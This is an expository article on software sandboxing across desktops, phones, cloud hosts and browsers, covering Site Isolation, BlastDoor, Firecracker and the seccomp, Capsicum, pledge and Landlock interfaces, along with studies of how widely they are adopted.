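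Ordinary desktop programs still ran with all the user's rights on Windows 8, and most developers kept writing those. Microsoft also sold tablets with Windows RT, a version that ran store apps but no desktop programs from other companies. They sold poorly, and in 2013 Microsoft wrote off $900 million, mostly on unsold tablets. In 2016 it began accepting converted desktop programs in its store and letting them run outside the AppContainer. The AppContainer was used more inside particular programs, such as Internet Explorer, which used it for Enhanced Protected Mode.

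The phone makers' first advantage was that there were no older iPhone or Android programs for a sandbox to break. Developers designed their apps around the limits from the beginning, and users had never had a phone program that could search all their files. On the Mac and Windows, the same limits took away features that people already used.

The second advantage was that app developers couldn't avoid the sandbox on phones. Android and iOS both sandbox every app, including those from outside Google's and Apple's stores. Outside the European Union, all iPhone apps must come from Apple's store, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*. On desktop computers, Apple required sandboxing only for apps in the Mac App Store, and Microsoft required it only for one kind of program.

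Once Android had old apps of its own, it had problems much like the desktop's, and Google had to tighten the rules gradually even though it had complete control of the platform. When Android 10 stopped apps from browsing shared folders directly, Google exempted apps written for earlier versions and let developers of newer apps opt out temporarily. Google applied the separate SELinux sandboxes only to apps written for Android 9 or later.

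### Strangers on the same server

A cloud company has even more reason to isolate its customers' programs, because one customer may be another's competitor, or an attacker who has signed up for an account. Amazon's Lambda service runs short programs, called functions, that customers upload. A function can need as little as 128 megabytes of memory, so a server with a terabyte of memory could hold about 8,000 of them.

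Amazon makes money by keeping those servers busy, which works best when the functions belong to unrelated customers. Suppose each function uses one unit of computing power on average and typically varies by one unit. Together, 100 unrelated functions use 100 units on average, but their total typically varies by only √100, or 10 units. The spare capacity needed to cover that variation falls from 100% of the average to 10%. Functions from one customer tend to get busy at the same time, which spoils this effect. Sharing each server among unrelated customers is therefore cheapest, but the isolation has to be good enough to allow it.

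Amazon has always used virtual machines, not just containers, to separate Lambda's customers. At first, it ran each customer's functions in containers inside that customer's own virtual machines. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) gives security as the reason for using virtual machines, and customers' demand for faster scaling as the reason for replacing the original ones with Firecracker's. It mentions no attack on Lambda, so the isolation was a precaution, and Firecracker reduced its overhead.

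The main objection to containers was that they share a kernel, and a service that accepts any Linux program can block few system calls. Agache and colleagues cite research in which only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, so the rarely used calls that a cloud host must permit for a few customers are likely to be the more dangerous ones. Containers can also leak information even if no program escapes, because Linux reports a great deal about the machine through special files, and engineers have had trouble hiding all of it from other containers on the same machine.

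Google's gVisor puts its second kernel, an ordinary process called the Sentry, between the container and the host. Google wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. When a program in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry handles as much of it as it can. In the original design, the Sentry opens a file by sending a request to a separate broker, the Gofer, which checks the request and returns a descriptor. The Sentry needs far fewer kinds of system call from the host than the programs it serves, so a filter can block the rest. An attacker must first take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the small part of the host kernel it can reach. System calls take longer under gVisor, and programs that depend on unusual Linux features may not work.

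Firecracker instead runs a real Linux kernel in each microVM. QEMU can simulate more than 40 devices, while Firecracker offers little more than a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The microVM gets a raw disk and runs its own file system on it, which keeps the attacker away from the host's complicated file-system code. Firecracker itself runs in a process sandbox, with chroot and a filter that allows 24 system calls. An attacker who breaks out of the virtual machine still has to escape this sandbox.

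Agache and colleagues compared Firecracker with QEMU and with Intel's Cloud Hypervisor, which shares much of Firecracker's code:

| | Firecracker | Cloud Hypervisor | QEMU | No virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra memory per virtual machine | 3 MB | 13 MB | 131 MB | – |
| Network speed, receiving | 15.6 Gb/s | 23.1 Gb/s | 23.8 Gb/s | 44.1 Gb/s |
| Network speed, sending | 14.2 Gb/s | 21.0 Gb/s | 20.4 Gb/s | 44.1 Gb/s |

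The memory figures matter most for Lambda. With QEMU, a 128-megabyte function would need less memory than its virtual machine adds. Once configured, Firecracker also started about twice as fast as QEMU. In a test that started 1,000 microVMs, 50 at a time, 99% took no more than 146 milliseconds each to start. Even that is too slow when a user is waiting, so Lambda keeps a few microVMs already started. If each takes 125 milliseconds to start, Lambda needs one in reserve for every eight it creates per second.

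Firecracker was much slower at reading from disk. It handled one request at a time and managed about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Its measured write speeds were inflated because it didn't make sure that data had reached the disk. Amazon was testing its own product, but it published the scripts and data, and Firecracker did worse in several of the comparisons. Amazon judged the speeds good enough for Lambda, whose customers it had been moving to Firecracker since 2018. Some makers of coding agents now run their agents in microVMs too.

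In November 2025 shared-kernel isolation failed without a bug in the kernel. Docker and Kubernetes, two widely used systems for running containers, use a tool called runc to set up each container. A notice on the mailing list oss-sec (2025) disclosed three serious flaws in runc, all allowing a full escape. Part of runc's job is to block access to special files that control the host's kernel. CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, explains in *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) that an attacker could get around this by starting a container with specially prepared storage settings. The attacker could then become root on the host, according to SecurityWeek's *Runc Vulnerabilities Can Be Exploited to Escape Containers*. Researchers had found the flaws, and runc's developers released fixes.

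The attack required some control over how the container started. A company that runs only its own programs can often deny attackers that control, but a cloud host may have to let customers choose startup settings or supply the files it builds their containers from. If the host runs each customer's containers inside a separate microVM, the same attack gives the customer root access only in that microVM, and the customer would need a second escape to reach anyone else's data.

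## Smaller compartments after new attacks: websites, media decoders and message parsers

Chrome's first sandbox protected the computer, but it didn't separate websites from each other the way cloud hosts separate customers on a shared server. A hijacked renderer could still take the user's cookies and passwords for every site, which became more serious as people moved their mail, documents and money onto websites. Phones had a similar problem, because one system process often handled media or messages from every untrusted source. Browser and phone makers divided their existing sandboxes into smaller ones.

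### One website per process

Site Isolation is Chrome's rule that a renderer may hold documents from only one website. The rule treats mail.google.com and pay.google.com as the same site (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019, *Site Isolation*). Separating such subdomains could have broken up to 13.4% of page loads, because those pages use an old feature that relaxes the boundary between subdomains.

The hardest part was frames, which are pages inside other pages. A news article may contain an advertisement, a video and a comment box from three other sites, and the old renderer handled them all together. When a page from a.com contains a frame from b.com, Chrome now does this:

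1. The browser process, Chrome's broker, gives the b.com frame a renderer of its own.
2. Each renderer gets a placeholder, called a proxy, for the document it doesn't hold. The proxy shows where the frame belongs in the page but not what is in it.
3. If the a.com page sends the frame a message, the browser process forwards it to the b.com renderer.
4. Each renderer draws its own part. Another process combines the pictures, so neither site can see the other's.

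Almost every feature that dealt with a whole page had to change. For example, to search a page for a word, the browser now has to query several renderers without revealing to one site whether the word appears in another site's frame.

Separate renderers don't protect a site's data if a malicious page can have that data delivered to its own renderer. The page could request the user's bank statement as an image. The image would fail to display, but the statement would already be in the renderer's memory. Chrome therefore checks responses before they reach the renderer and blocks HTML, JSON and XML from other sites, since these formats often carry private data. Websites label many files wrongly, so Chrome also confirms each file's type by reading its beginning. With this check, Chrome blocks fewer than 1% of responses, whereas relying on the labels would have blocked 20%. Images, videos and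 scripts from other sites still get through because ordinary pages need them.

A hijacked renderer can also misreport which site it is handling. The browser process keeps its own record, as OpenSSH's monitor does for logins, and blocks access to another site's cookies or passwords.

### What Spectre changed

Charlie Reis, who led the project, had built a prototype of a multi-process browser in 2007. His *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre* dates the start of the Site Isolation team to 2013. The work took five years, and about 350 contributors added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. The team was originally concerned about an attacker who had exploited a bug in the renderer.

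In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in any company's software, discovered a different danger, Spectre. The industry prepared defenses in secret until Spectre and a related flaw, Meltdown, became public in January 2018.

Spectre exploits guesses that processors make to save time. Suppose a program checks that a position is inside a list before reading the item there. If the list's length is slow to arrive from memory, the processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads ahead. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read leaves a trace in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can work out the discarded value by timing later reads.

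A web page's JavaScript could repeat this to read anything in its own process, including data from other sites. The attack didn't rely on a browser bug, so browser makers couldn't stop it by fixing one.

They first reduced the precision of the clocks that web pages could use and disabled SharedArrayBuffer, a feature that pages could use to build a precise clock. This disrupted legitimate programs such as AutoCAD, and attackers could find other ways to measure time. Changes to JavaScript compilers slowed some programs by up to 15% and still missed some variants of the attack. The remaining option was to assume that the attack would work and keep other sites' data out of the attacking page's process. Chrome's developers were already building that separation, and now they had to, in Reis's words, "hurry up and get it ready".

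By then Google had used the new frames to separate browser extensions from web pages, which affected only about 1% of page loads. It also let companies isolate sites of their choice. In mid-2018, with Chrome 67, it turned on Site Isolation for all sites on desktop. The checks for false claims from compromised renderers, part of the project's original purpose, were still unfinished. Spectre only lets an attacker read memory, so Google could release Site Isolation before the checks were finished. Spectre explains why Google hurried the release and left the checks for later, but not why it decided to build Site Isolation.

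Mozilla's reasons were more directly tied to Spectre. Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze, quoted by The Hacker News (2021), said that only separate processes could provide the memory protection needed against such attacks. By December 2021, Firefox, too, gave each site its own process on desktop computers.

### The memory cost

Reis and colleagues measured the cost among Chrome users on Windows in October 2018 by comparing equal groups with and without Site Isolation:

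| | Median, without → with | 99th percentile, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes | 4.4 → 6.2 | 35.0 → 52.7 |
| Memory per renderer | 87 → 42 MB | 714 → 510 MB |
| Total browser memory | 610 → 685 MB | 5,777 → 6,274 MB |

The number of processes rose by almost half, but total memory rose by only 9–13%, because Chrome spread the same pages over more, smaller processes. Chrome also saves memory by letting a frame share a process with another tab that shows the same site, but this doesn't help someone with only one tab open. In a test of single pages, a page that needed 10 processes used 89% more memory.

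Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. The slowdown was larger, up to 28%, when users went back or forward to a page, because such pages often load from the computer's own storage, which leaves less waiting time in which to start a new process.

Site Isolation also seems to have done its original job. Chrome received nine reports of bugs that let one site read another's data in the six months before the release and two in the six months after, both of which Site Isolation would have stopped. These numbers are small, but the researchers also looked at 94 such bugs from 2014 to 2018 and concluded that the design would generally have contained them, except where they exposed data it doesn't cover, such as images.

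Phones have less memory to spare. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* reports that Chrome 77 for Android isolated only sites that users log into. Site isolation defended against Spectre on Android, but it defended against a fully hijacked renderer only on desktop computers.

### Android's media server

Android's separate app identities did little to protect a service that all apps shared. Until 2016, a single process, mediaserver, handled most sound, pictures and video. It ran in a sandbox, but Google's *Hardening the media stack* (2016) acknowledges that the sandbox allowed access to the camera, microphone, phone, Bluetooth and internet.

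In 2015 researchers disclosed a series of flaws in libstagefright, the library that Android's mediaserver used to read media files. An attacker could exploit some of them by sending a video message, which the phone might process before the owner opened it. The flaws could affect close to a billion people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Android N Media Stack Sandboxing Could Protect Against Future 'Stagefright' Vulnerabilities*.

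Most of the bugs were integer overflows. A 32-bit number can't exceed 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to that gives zero. If a video file specifies a size of 4,294,967,290 bytes and the program adds another 10, the result is 4, so the program reserves four bytes and then copies in far more.

Android 7.0, released in 2016, stopped the media code when such a sum overflowed. It also split mediaserver into separate processes. File parsers and codecs (the code that compresses and decompresses media) ran in sandboxes with few permissions, and the camera, sound system and copy protection ran in other processes. An attacker who took over libstagefright could no longer use the camera or the internet directly, and a filter blocked many system calls.

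The published flaws clearly influenced this redesign, although researchers rather than attackers had found them. Google divided the media code again in 2019, when Android 10 moved software codecs into a tighter sandbox. Vander Stoep and Zhang (2019) report that about 80% of the serious media flaws in 2018 had been in those codecs. Google would now rate the same flaws as less severe, because an attacker who exploited one would gain less.

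The lower rating turned out to have a downside. Google Project Zero (2026) described how its researchers took over a Pixel 9 phone using an audio message and only two flaws. Google's messaging app uses AI to transcribe incoming audio before the owner opens the message. The phone therefore passed the message to every available decoder, including one from Dolby for formats that messages rarely contain. A flaw in that decoder gave the researchers control of its process. A second flaw, in a driver (kernel code that operates a piece of hardware), gave them control of the kernel.

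Android's source code includes a system-call filter for the decoder, but it was missing on the Pixel 9. The researchers estimated that the filter would have added at least a month to their about 11 weeks of work.

Google initially rated both flaws as moderate. The Dolby flaw alone left an attacker inside a sandbox, and an attacker needed to get into a process with access to the driver before using the driver flaw. Each rating made sense for a single flaw, but an attacker who combined the two could take control of the phone. Pixel owners got the Dolby fix on 5 January 2026, 82 days after the flaw became public. Google has since decided to rate similar flaws as critical in future.

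Apple's version of the Dolby decoder includes an automatic check that stops it from writing outside its memory. That check, rather than the sandbox, is why the researchers haven't managed to exploit the Dolby flaw on an iPhone.

### BlastDoor and the code left outside it

A zero-click attack requires no action from the victim. Messaging apps are a natural target because a phone parses a message when it arrives, if only to show a notification. Groß (2020) described how an attacker who knew someone's phone number or email address could take over their iPhone through Apple's iMessage within a few minutes.

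With iOS 14, in September 2020, Apple moved most of the parsing into a new process called BlastDoor. Groß (2021) examined Apple's software and found that it handles a message like this:

1. One process receives the message and another decrypts it.
2. A process called imagent, which used to do the parsing, forwards the contents to BlastDoor.
3. BlastDoor unpacks them, checks that each field has the right type, and returns the result to imagent.
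4. If there is an attachment, another process downloads it. For a web link, BlastDoor then prepares the preview.

BlastDoor can't open network connections or use hardware drivers, and it can reach almost no files. Apple wrote most of it in Swift, which prevents most memory errors, but kept some older code, including the C library that parses XML. To slow repeated attacks, Apple also made the phone wait twice as long after each crash before restarting the process, up to about 20 minutes.

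Earlier attacks may have prompted Apple to redesign iMessage, but the ones that Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, reported in December 2020 came too late to have started the work. These were zero-click attacks on journalists' iPhones, mainly in July and August 2020, and Apple released the redesign in September. Citizen Lab said it didn't believe the exploit worked on iOS 14, and a journalist quoted in Security Boulevard's *BlastDoor* (2021) thought that Apple had reacted specifically to attacks on iMessage. The blog post *iMessage’s BlastDoor Sandbox* quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who understood that the project had taken years.

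Attackers soon found a parser that Apple had left outside BlastDoor. In 2021 Citizen Lab captured FORCEDENTRY, an exploit used against a Saudi activist, and attributed it to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. As Beer and Groß (2021) explain, Apple wanted GIF animations to repeat forever, so a process outside BlastDoor rewrote every incoming file whose name ended in .gif. The image library chose a decoder from the file's contents, not its name, so a different type of file named .gif could reach any of more than 20 decoders.

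NSO's file was a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, an old format for scanned documents. Like libstagefright, the decoder had an integer overflow. JBIG2 doesn't support scripts, but it lets a file combine pixels with logical operations such as AND and XOR. NSO used more than 70,000 such commands to build a small computer inside the decoder, which ran the first steps of the sandbox escape. The escape itself used only logic bugs, according to Beer and Groß (2022), so checks against memory errors wouldn't have stopped it. Apple moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor with iOS 15.

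In September 2023 Citizen Lab reported another NSO exploit, BLASTPASS, which used a flaw in WebP image code. The attackers hid a WebP image in a file meant for Apple's Wallet app. Beer (2025), in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, found that BlastDoor opened the image and that the attackers had written their code to run there, contrary to an early theory that the Wallet file caused the phone to open the image outside BlastDoor. Because the attack could take over fully updated iPhones, the attackers must also have had a way to escape BlastDoor.

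But the early theory wasn't entirely wrong. Beer later received crash records from attacks in November 2023, and two of them strongly suggest that the same image code could also be reached in the Messages app, outside BlastDoor. Apple had fixed the WebP flaw by then, but it evidently hadn't moved all the parsing into BlastDoor.

### Confining one library

Even with Site Isolation, a renderer contains both a site's private data and dozens of libraries that decode pictures, fonts and sound from elsewhere. In *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) restored an old flaw in a video library used by Firefox and Chrome, then put a malicious video on a page at sites.google.com. The video triggered the flaw in both browsers, even with Chrome's Site Isolation on. Because Gmail belongs to the same site, an attacker might have gained control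 of the victim's email.

RLBox confines individual libraries inside the renderer. It uses the approach that Wahbe and colleagues introduced in 1993, adding instructions that keep a library within its own memory. The data a library returns can still be dangerous. For example, a JPEG decoder may return the number of bytes Firefox should skip. If an attacker controls the decoder, that number could make Firefox access memory outside the picture's. RLBox marks everything that comes from the library as "tainted", and Firefox will not compile until a programmer has dealt with each tainted value. Confining a library took a little over two days on average.

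The researchers confined six libraries and tested the result on 11 websites, using either checked code or separate processes:

| | Checked code | Separate processes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra page-loading time | 3% | 13% |
| Extra memory at the peak | 25% | 18% |

Keeping the slowdown to 13% took careful tuning, including reserving a processor core for the sandboxed libraries. Without that tuning, separate processes made pages 167% slower. The extra memory use was temporary, because Firefox could remove a sandbox after decoding the file.

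For the released browser, the team first compiled the library to WebAssembly, which restricts the memory the library can access, and then compiled the result to machine code. They began in 2020 with Graphite, a font library that few websites use but Firefox has to support. The sandbox made Graphite 85% slower, but users wouldn't notice because the network and images account for much more of a page's loading time.

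Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) announced RLBox for all versions of Firefox, covering Graphite, a spelling checker, an XML parser and two libraries for sound and font files. According to the announcement, nobody would seriously consider giving the XML parser its own process. The list didn't include the JPEG and PNG decoders from the 2020 tests. Some components are unsuitable for RLBox because they share too much memory with the rest of the browser or can't tolerate even a small slowdown. Mozilla also began paying researchers who could escape an RLBox sandbox, even if they hadn't found a flaw in the library inside it.

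### The Rule of 2

Chrome's engineers reached a similar limit. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, examined 912 serious security bugs reported since 2015 and found that about 70% were memory errors. Containing them in more sandboxes would have required more processes, and on Android each extra process makes the system more likely to close the user's other apps and tabs to free memory.

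Chrome's network service parses complicated data from every website in one process, so an attacker who takes it over can affect all of those sites. Giving each site its own network process would limit the damage but greatly increase the number of processes.

Chromium's Rule of 2 says that a piece of code may have at most two of these properties:

- it handles untrusted data;
- its programming language allows memory errors, as C++ does;
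- it runs with high privileges.

A C++ image decoder therefore has to run in a sandbox, while one written in a safer language, such as Rust, may run in a more privileged process. Chrome's developers sometimes couldn't release a feature because the rule required a new process that would use too many resources. They concluded that preventing memory errors now took fewer resources than any other way of staying ahead of attackers, though they would still need sandboxes.

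In October 2020 Google fixed a zero-day in Chrome. According to Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues in *RLBox*, a flaw in another developer's library was a key step in the attack. The library was FreeType, which draws fonts. In 2025 Google announced that Chrome had replaced FreeType with a library written in Rust for web fonts on Linux, Android and ChromeOS.

Rust can't solve the same problem in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, because V8 generates machine code while a page is running. If a logic error makes V8 treat a necessary safety check as redundant, the machine code will lack that check, whatever language V8 itself is written in. Google has therefore built another sandbox inside the renderer. It reserves a terabyte of memory addresses for JavaScript's data and replaces direct addresses within that region with 40-bit offsets from its start, which are too short to point outside it. V8 refers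 to anything outside the region by its entry number in a protected table.

The V8 sandbox is meant to stop a bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine from corrupting memory in the rest of the process. Its designers assume that an attacker may still read memory outside the sandbox, for instance with Spectre, so Chrome still needs Site Isolation. The sandbox also doesn't protect the current site, since an attacker who controls the JavaScript engine already controls the page. In 2024 Google started paying researchers for ways around the sandbox, but said some problems still had to be fixed before it would be a strong boundary.

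In Android 16, Google lets a media codec run inside the app instead of in a separate process if the codec is written in a memory-safe language. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android 16 even better at streaming music* (2025) reports that communication between the app and the codec's process took up to half the processor time spent on AAC, a common audio format. In April 2025 every codec on a Pixel 9 Pro still ran in a separate sandbox, because the companies that supply them had not yet rewritten them.

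## Why most desktop and server programs still run without a sandbox

Google, Apple and Mozilla had large teams to split up their browsers and phone services. Most desktop and server programs come from much smaller teams, often from a single volunteer. Few have suffered a known attack that might have pushed their developers to add a sandbox, and outside the app stores no platform owner requires one. A developer who wants one can make the program restrict itself with a few system calls. The operating systems Linux, FreeBSD and OpenBSD each have their own calls for this, but few programs use them.

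### Four ways to give up rights

A program that sandboxes itself starts with its user's normal rights and does the work that requires them. Then, before reading any untrusted data, it has the kernel permanently remove rights.

On Linux, the older interface is seccomp, which gained programmable filters in 2012. The kernel runs the filter at every system call and gives it the call's number and raw arguments. The filter can then allow the call, return an error or kill the process. It can check arguments that are plain numbers, for example to allow writing only to one open file. But a program that opens a file passes the memory address where the file's name is stored, and the filter isn't allowed to read the name there, because another thread could change it after the check. Seccomp can therefore stop a program from opening files, but it can't limit the program to files in one folder.

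FreeBSD's Capsicum controls access through file descriptors. After a program enters "capability mode", it can't open anything by name. It can use only the descriptors it already has or gets from a broker, and each can carry limits such as read-only access. The main drawback is that developers often have to redesign the program (Salaün, 2024, *Landlock*).

OpenBSD has two calls that programs can use to restrict themselves, pledge and unveil. Pledge divides what programs do into about three dozen groups of features, according to the *PLEDGE(2)* manual page. A program lists the groups it will still need, called promises, and the kernel kills it for most attempts to use anything else. Unveil hides all files except those under listed paths.

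Landlock, which Salaün created, has been part of Linux since version 5.13 in 2021. Any process can use it without administrator rights to restrict access to files, network ports and some other resources. It doesn't reduce the kernel code an attacker can reach, but a program can also use seccomp, which Salaün still considers valuable for protecting the kernel.

| | seccomp | Capsicum | pledge and unveil | Landlock |
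|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it allow one folder and refuse the rest? | No | Yes, through a descriptor opened earlier | Yes | Yes |
| What does a forbidden action cause? | Whatever the filter specifies | An error | Usually death for pledge, an error for unveil | An error |
| Who keeps the list of system calls up to date? | Each program's developers | FreeBSD | OpenBSD | Nobody, because there is no list |

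### A file converter in two sandboxes

Suppose a small program converts notes.md, a text file in the Markdown format, into a web page called notes.html. On OpenBSD, its developer could write this, leaving out the checks for errors:

```
unveil("notes.md", "r");
unveil("notes.html", "wc");
pledge("stdio rpath wpath cpath", NULL);

in  = open("notes.md", O_RDONLY);
out = open("notes.html", O_WRONLY | O_CREAT | O_TRUNC, 0644);

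pledge("stdio", NULL);
convert(in, out);
```

The first two lines hide every file except these two. The first pledge limits the program to basic input and output (`stdio`) and to reading, writing and creating files, which rules out network access. The program then opens both files. Just before the conversion starts, the second pledge removes the right to open files. An attacker who exploits a bug in `convert` can put anything in notes.html but can't open another file, contact a server or start a program.

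The unveil lines add little protection here because the converter soon stops opening files. They would matter if it had to read pictures mentioned in the notes. The developer would then keep `rpath` during the conversion and unveil the picture folder.

*Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) reports that lowdown, a real Markdown converter, uses the same two stages on OpenBSD but only the second on FreeBSD. For Linux, its developers had added build checks and tests for seccomp, but the converter itself never used seccomp.

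A first attempt at the missing Linux version, with a library that writes the filter code, might look like this:

```
in  = open("notes.md", O_RDONLY);
out = open("notes.html", O_WRONLY | O_CREAT | O_TRUNC, 0644);

#define ALLOW(call, ...) \
    seccomp_rule_add(filter, SCMP_ACT_ALLOW, SCMP_SYS(call), __VA_ARGS__)

filter = seccomp_init(SCMP_ACT_KILL_PROCESS);
ALLOW(read, 1, SCMP_A0(SCMP_CMP_EQ, in));
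ALLOW(write, 1, SCMP_A0(SCMP_CMP_EQ, out));
ALLOW(fstat, 0);
ALLOW(brk, 0);
ALLOW(mmap, 0);
ALLOW(munmap, 0);
ALLOW(exit_group, 0);
seccomp_load(filter);
convert(in, out);
```

`ALLOW`, defined near the top, adds a call to the filter's list, and the filter kills the process if it makes a call that isn't listed. The converter may read only from the first file and write only to the second. The other allowed calls get a file's details, manage memory and end the program. This filter is much stricter than OpenBSD's `stdio` promise, which allows 69 system calls.

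Some developers do use seccomp this precisely. On Linux, the network tool arping's filter allows nine system calls and checks the arguments of several. On OpenBSD, arping uses two `pledge` promises and unveils the entire file system. The developer of xwallpaper, which sets desktop backgrounds, instead copied all 69 calls from the `stdio` promise into a seccomp filter, with comments naming the matching promises.

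### When a library makes a new call

The converter's developer never called `fstat` or `mmap` directly. The C library makes those calls, so the filter has to match whatever that library does. If the converter tries to print an error message, the kernel kills it, because the message goes to a descriptor that isn't on the list. On Alpine Linux, the kernel would kill it at once, because Alpine's C library, musl, reads and writes buffered files with `readv` and `writev` instead of `read` and `write`.

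An update can cause the same failure on a computer where the filter used to work. In 2021, version 2.33 of glibc, the usual C library on Linux, began using `newfstatat` instead of `fstat` to get an open file's details. Filters that listed only `fstat` stopped working, and Chrome's needed a fix. The nine calls that arping allows include both. Adding `newfstatat` to the converter's list loosens the sandbox, because that call can also look up a file by name. The filter can't read the name, so a hijacked converter could find out which files the user has.

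On OpenBSD the converter would keep working after such a change, because the `stdio` promise describes a purpose and OpenBSD's developers decide which system calls belong to it. The change wouldn't affect Landlock's rules either, because they don't refer to system calls.

Landlock has a different compatibility problem, because it gained its features gradually. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's documentation, describes version 12 of the interface. A program is supposed to check which version the kernel has and use the restrictions that version supports. It must also list each kind of action to restrict, so that a system update can't make the sandbox stricter and break the program.

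A program that uses Landlock protects its users less on older kernels. Debian 12 came with Linux 6.1, which has version 2 of Landlock. Version 2 can't restrict network connections or stop a program from truncating files. With that version, a hijacked converter that used only Landlock couldn't read the user's other documents, but it could empty them all. Even the newest version can't restrict some actions, such as changing a file's permissions or reading its metadata.

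Seccomp also takes more code. Alhindi and Hallett found that gmid, a server for a simple alternative to the web, needs 549 lines for its seccomp sandbox, 96 for OpenBSD's pledge and unveil, and 28 for FreeBSD's Capsicum. DevSecFlops' *source code sandboxing* (2025) reports that the documentation a developer must read is about seven times as long for seccomp as for the OpenBSD and FreeBSD interfaces. It also compares how often OpenSSH's developers changed each of their sandboxes, and calls the upkeep of the seccomp one "considerable".

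The server gmid runs scripts, which may need more rights than the server itself. Under seccomp and Capsicum, a script would inherit the server's sandbox, so the developer had to split off a second process, without a sandbox, to start scripts. On OpenBSD he could restrict both processes, because a newly started program doesn't keep the restrictions set by pledge unless the developer requests it with an extra argument, which RubyDoc.info describes. This makes pledge easier to add to existing programs, but an attacker who takes over a process that may start programs can start one without restrictions, unless the developer has limited which programs it can start.

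### How few packages use them

Alhindi and Hallett searched the source code of nearly all packages for the four systems between April and August 2023. They also installed each system and counted how many of the processes running after startup were sandboxed.

| | Packages that use a sandbox call directly | Packages that depend on one that does | Sandboxed processes after startup |
|---|---|---|---|
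| Debian | 406 of 59,893 (0.68%) | 17% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | 396 of 63,706 (0.62%) | 37% | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | 114 of 7,700 (1.48%) | 25% | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD | 43 of 30,763 (0.14%) | 45% | 3 of 47 |

According to the paper's summary, less than 1% of packages use these mechanisms directly. The combined figure for the four systems is 0.59%, but the claim does not hold for OpenBSD alone.

The share of packages that depend on a sandboxed one is a poor measure of protection. The terminal program deepin-terminal counts toward that share because it depends on the OpenSSH client through a chain of other packages. But OpenSSH's sandbox doesn't protect against an attacker who exploits a bug in the terminal's own code.

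The direct figures overstate sandbox use in some ways and understate it in others. Debian's 406 packages include 97 versions of Firefox, so they represent far fewer separate programs. But the totals also include documentation-only packages, which nobody would sandbox. The researchers searched C, C++ and shell files, so a program in another language could count only through a dependency. They also left out sandboxes that a packager or administrator applies from outside. Even if the true figure were several times higher, most programs would have no sandbox of their own.

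The biggest omission from the package search is the BSDs' core programs, which come with the operating system and not as packages. These are the programs OpenBSD's developers have worked on most.

Many of the Linux programs that did restrict themselves were virtual machine and container tools, whose purpose is isolation. No package used Landlock for an actual sandbox, and it appeared only in kernel tests and a sample program. On OpenBSD, about two thirds of the programs that restricted themselves were network programs and small utilities.

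About four fifths of the Linux packages that used seccomp also checked system call arguments, one of the difficult parts that Alhindi and Hallett had expected developers to avoid. But the package search found only developers who had persisted with seccomp, so it couldn't measure how many others had given up.

In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) asked seven developers who already knew seccomp to sandbox the same application. Each took a different approach, and their solutions differed too. The study reports many difficulties with seccomp, though seven people are too few to show how common each one is. A typical developer, without their experience, would probably find the job harder. The variety also makes filters harder to review, since there is no standard solution to compare them with.

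### OpenBSD changes both sides

Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari (2026) concluded in *A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils* that adopting sandboxes is "not necessarily as troublesome" as the literature often suggests. They counted the uses of pledge and unveil in OpenBSD's own programs and libraries over 19 releases and found nearly linear growth. The developers had added the calls to many programs before the calls appeared in an official release.

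Both results can be right, because OpenBSD's developers control the kernel, the C library and the programs. When they change one, they can adjust the others and release everything together. For example, time zone files caused trouble for Java's Security Manager, and a program may need one after it has given up file access. *A quick look at __pledge_open(2)* shows that OpenBSD's C library has a special way to open a few fixed files despite the program's promises, and that the kernel contains the list of allowed locations.

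Linux's developers couldn't easily do this. They don't decide where each distribution keeps its files or which C library it uses, and a distribution may offer several kernels for the same set of programs. Salaün says this is why Landlock's interface has to be more general than pledge.

OpenBSD's developers can also rearrange a program to suit its sandbox. On 30 September 2026, one of them removed a promise from rpki-client, which checks internet routing data, because the program now opened what it needed sooner (OpenBSD, 2026). An outside developer could make the same kind of change, but would have to care about an operating system that few of their program's users run.

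The 2023 figures support this explanation. With the same simple interface, pledge, 33 of 36 processes in a fresh OpenBSD installation were sandboxed, compared with only 1.48% of OpenBSD's packages, most of which come from outside developers. The two groups aren't directly comparable, since the packages include fonts and documentation while the processes are mostly system services. But the gap is too large for pledge's simplicity to be the whole reason for its success.

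A project can control the whole system and still sandbox few of its programs. FreeBSD also develops its kernel and core programs together, but only 3 of its 47 processes were sandboxed. Part of the difference from OpenBSD may be that programs usually need more redesign to use FreeBSD's Capsicum than OpenBSD's pledge. A project also has to decide that sandboxing its programs is worth the work, and OpenBSD's developers sandboxed programs across the system without waiting for each one to be attacked.

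The number of calls doesn't show how tight the sandboxes are. According to a listing on isopenbsdsecu.re, OpenBSD's SSH client at one point restricted itself to 13 groups of features, but an attacker who took it over could still do a lot, because those groups included reading, writing and creating files, connecting to the internet and starting other programs.

### Should authors or packagers write the policy?

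Linux packagers could do some of what OpenBSD's developers do, because they choose which versions of programs and libraries go together. Matthew Fernandez proposed this on the oss-security mailing list in October 2023. He helped maintain a large, old program with known memory errors and too few maintainers. The maintainers wanted to sandbox it but didn't know which system calls it made, because people could build it with different libraries and load plug-ins. Each distribution's packager, however, knew which libraries were in use. Fernandez wrote that projects like his would gladly opt in if distributions offered a sandbox.

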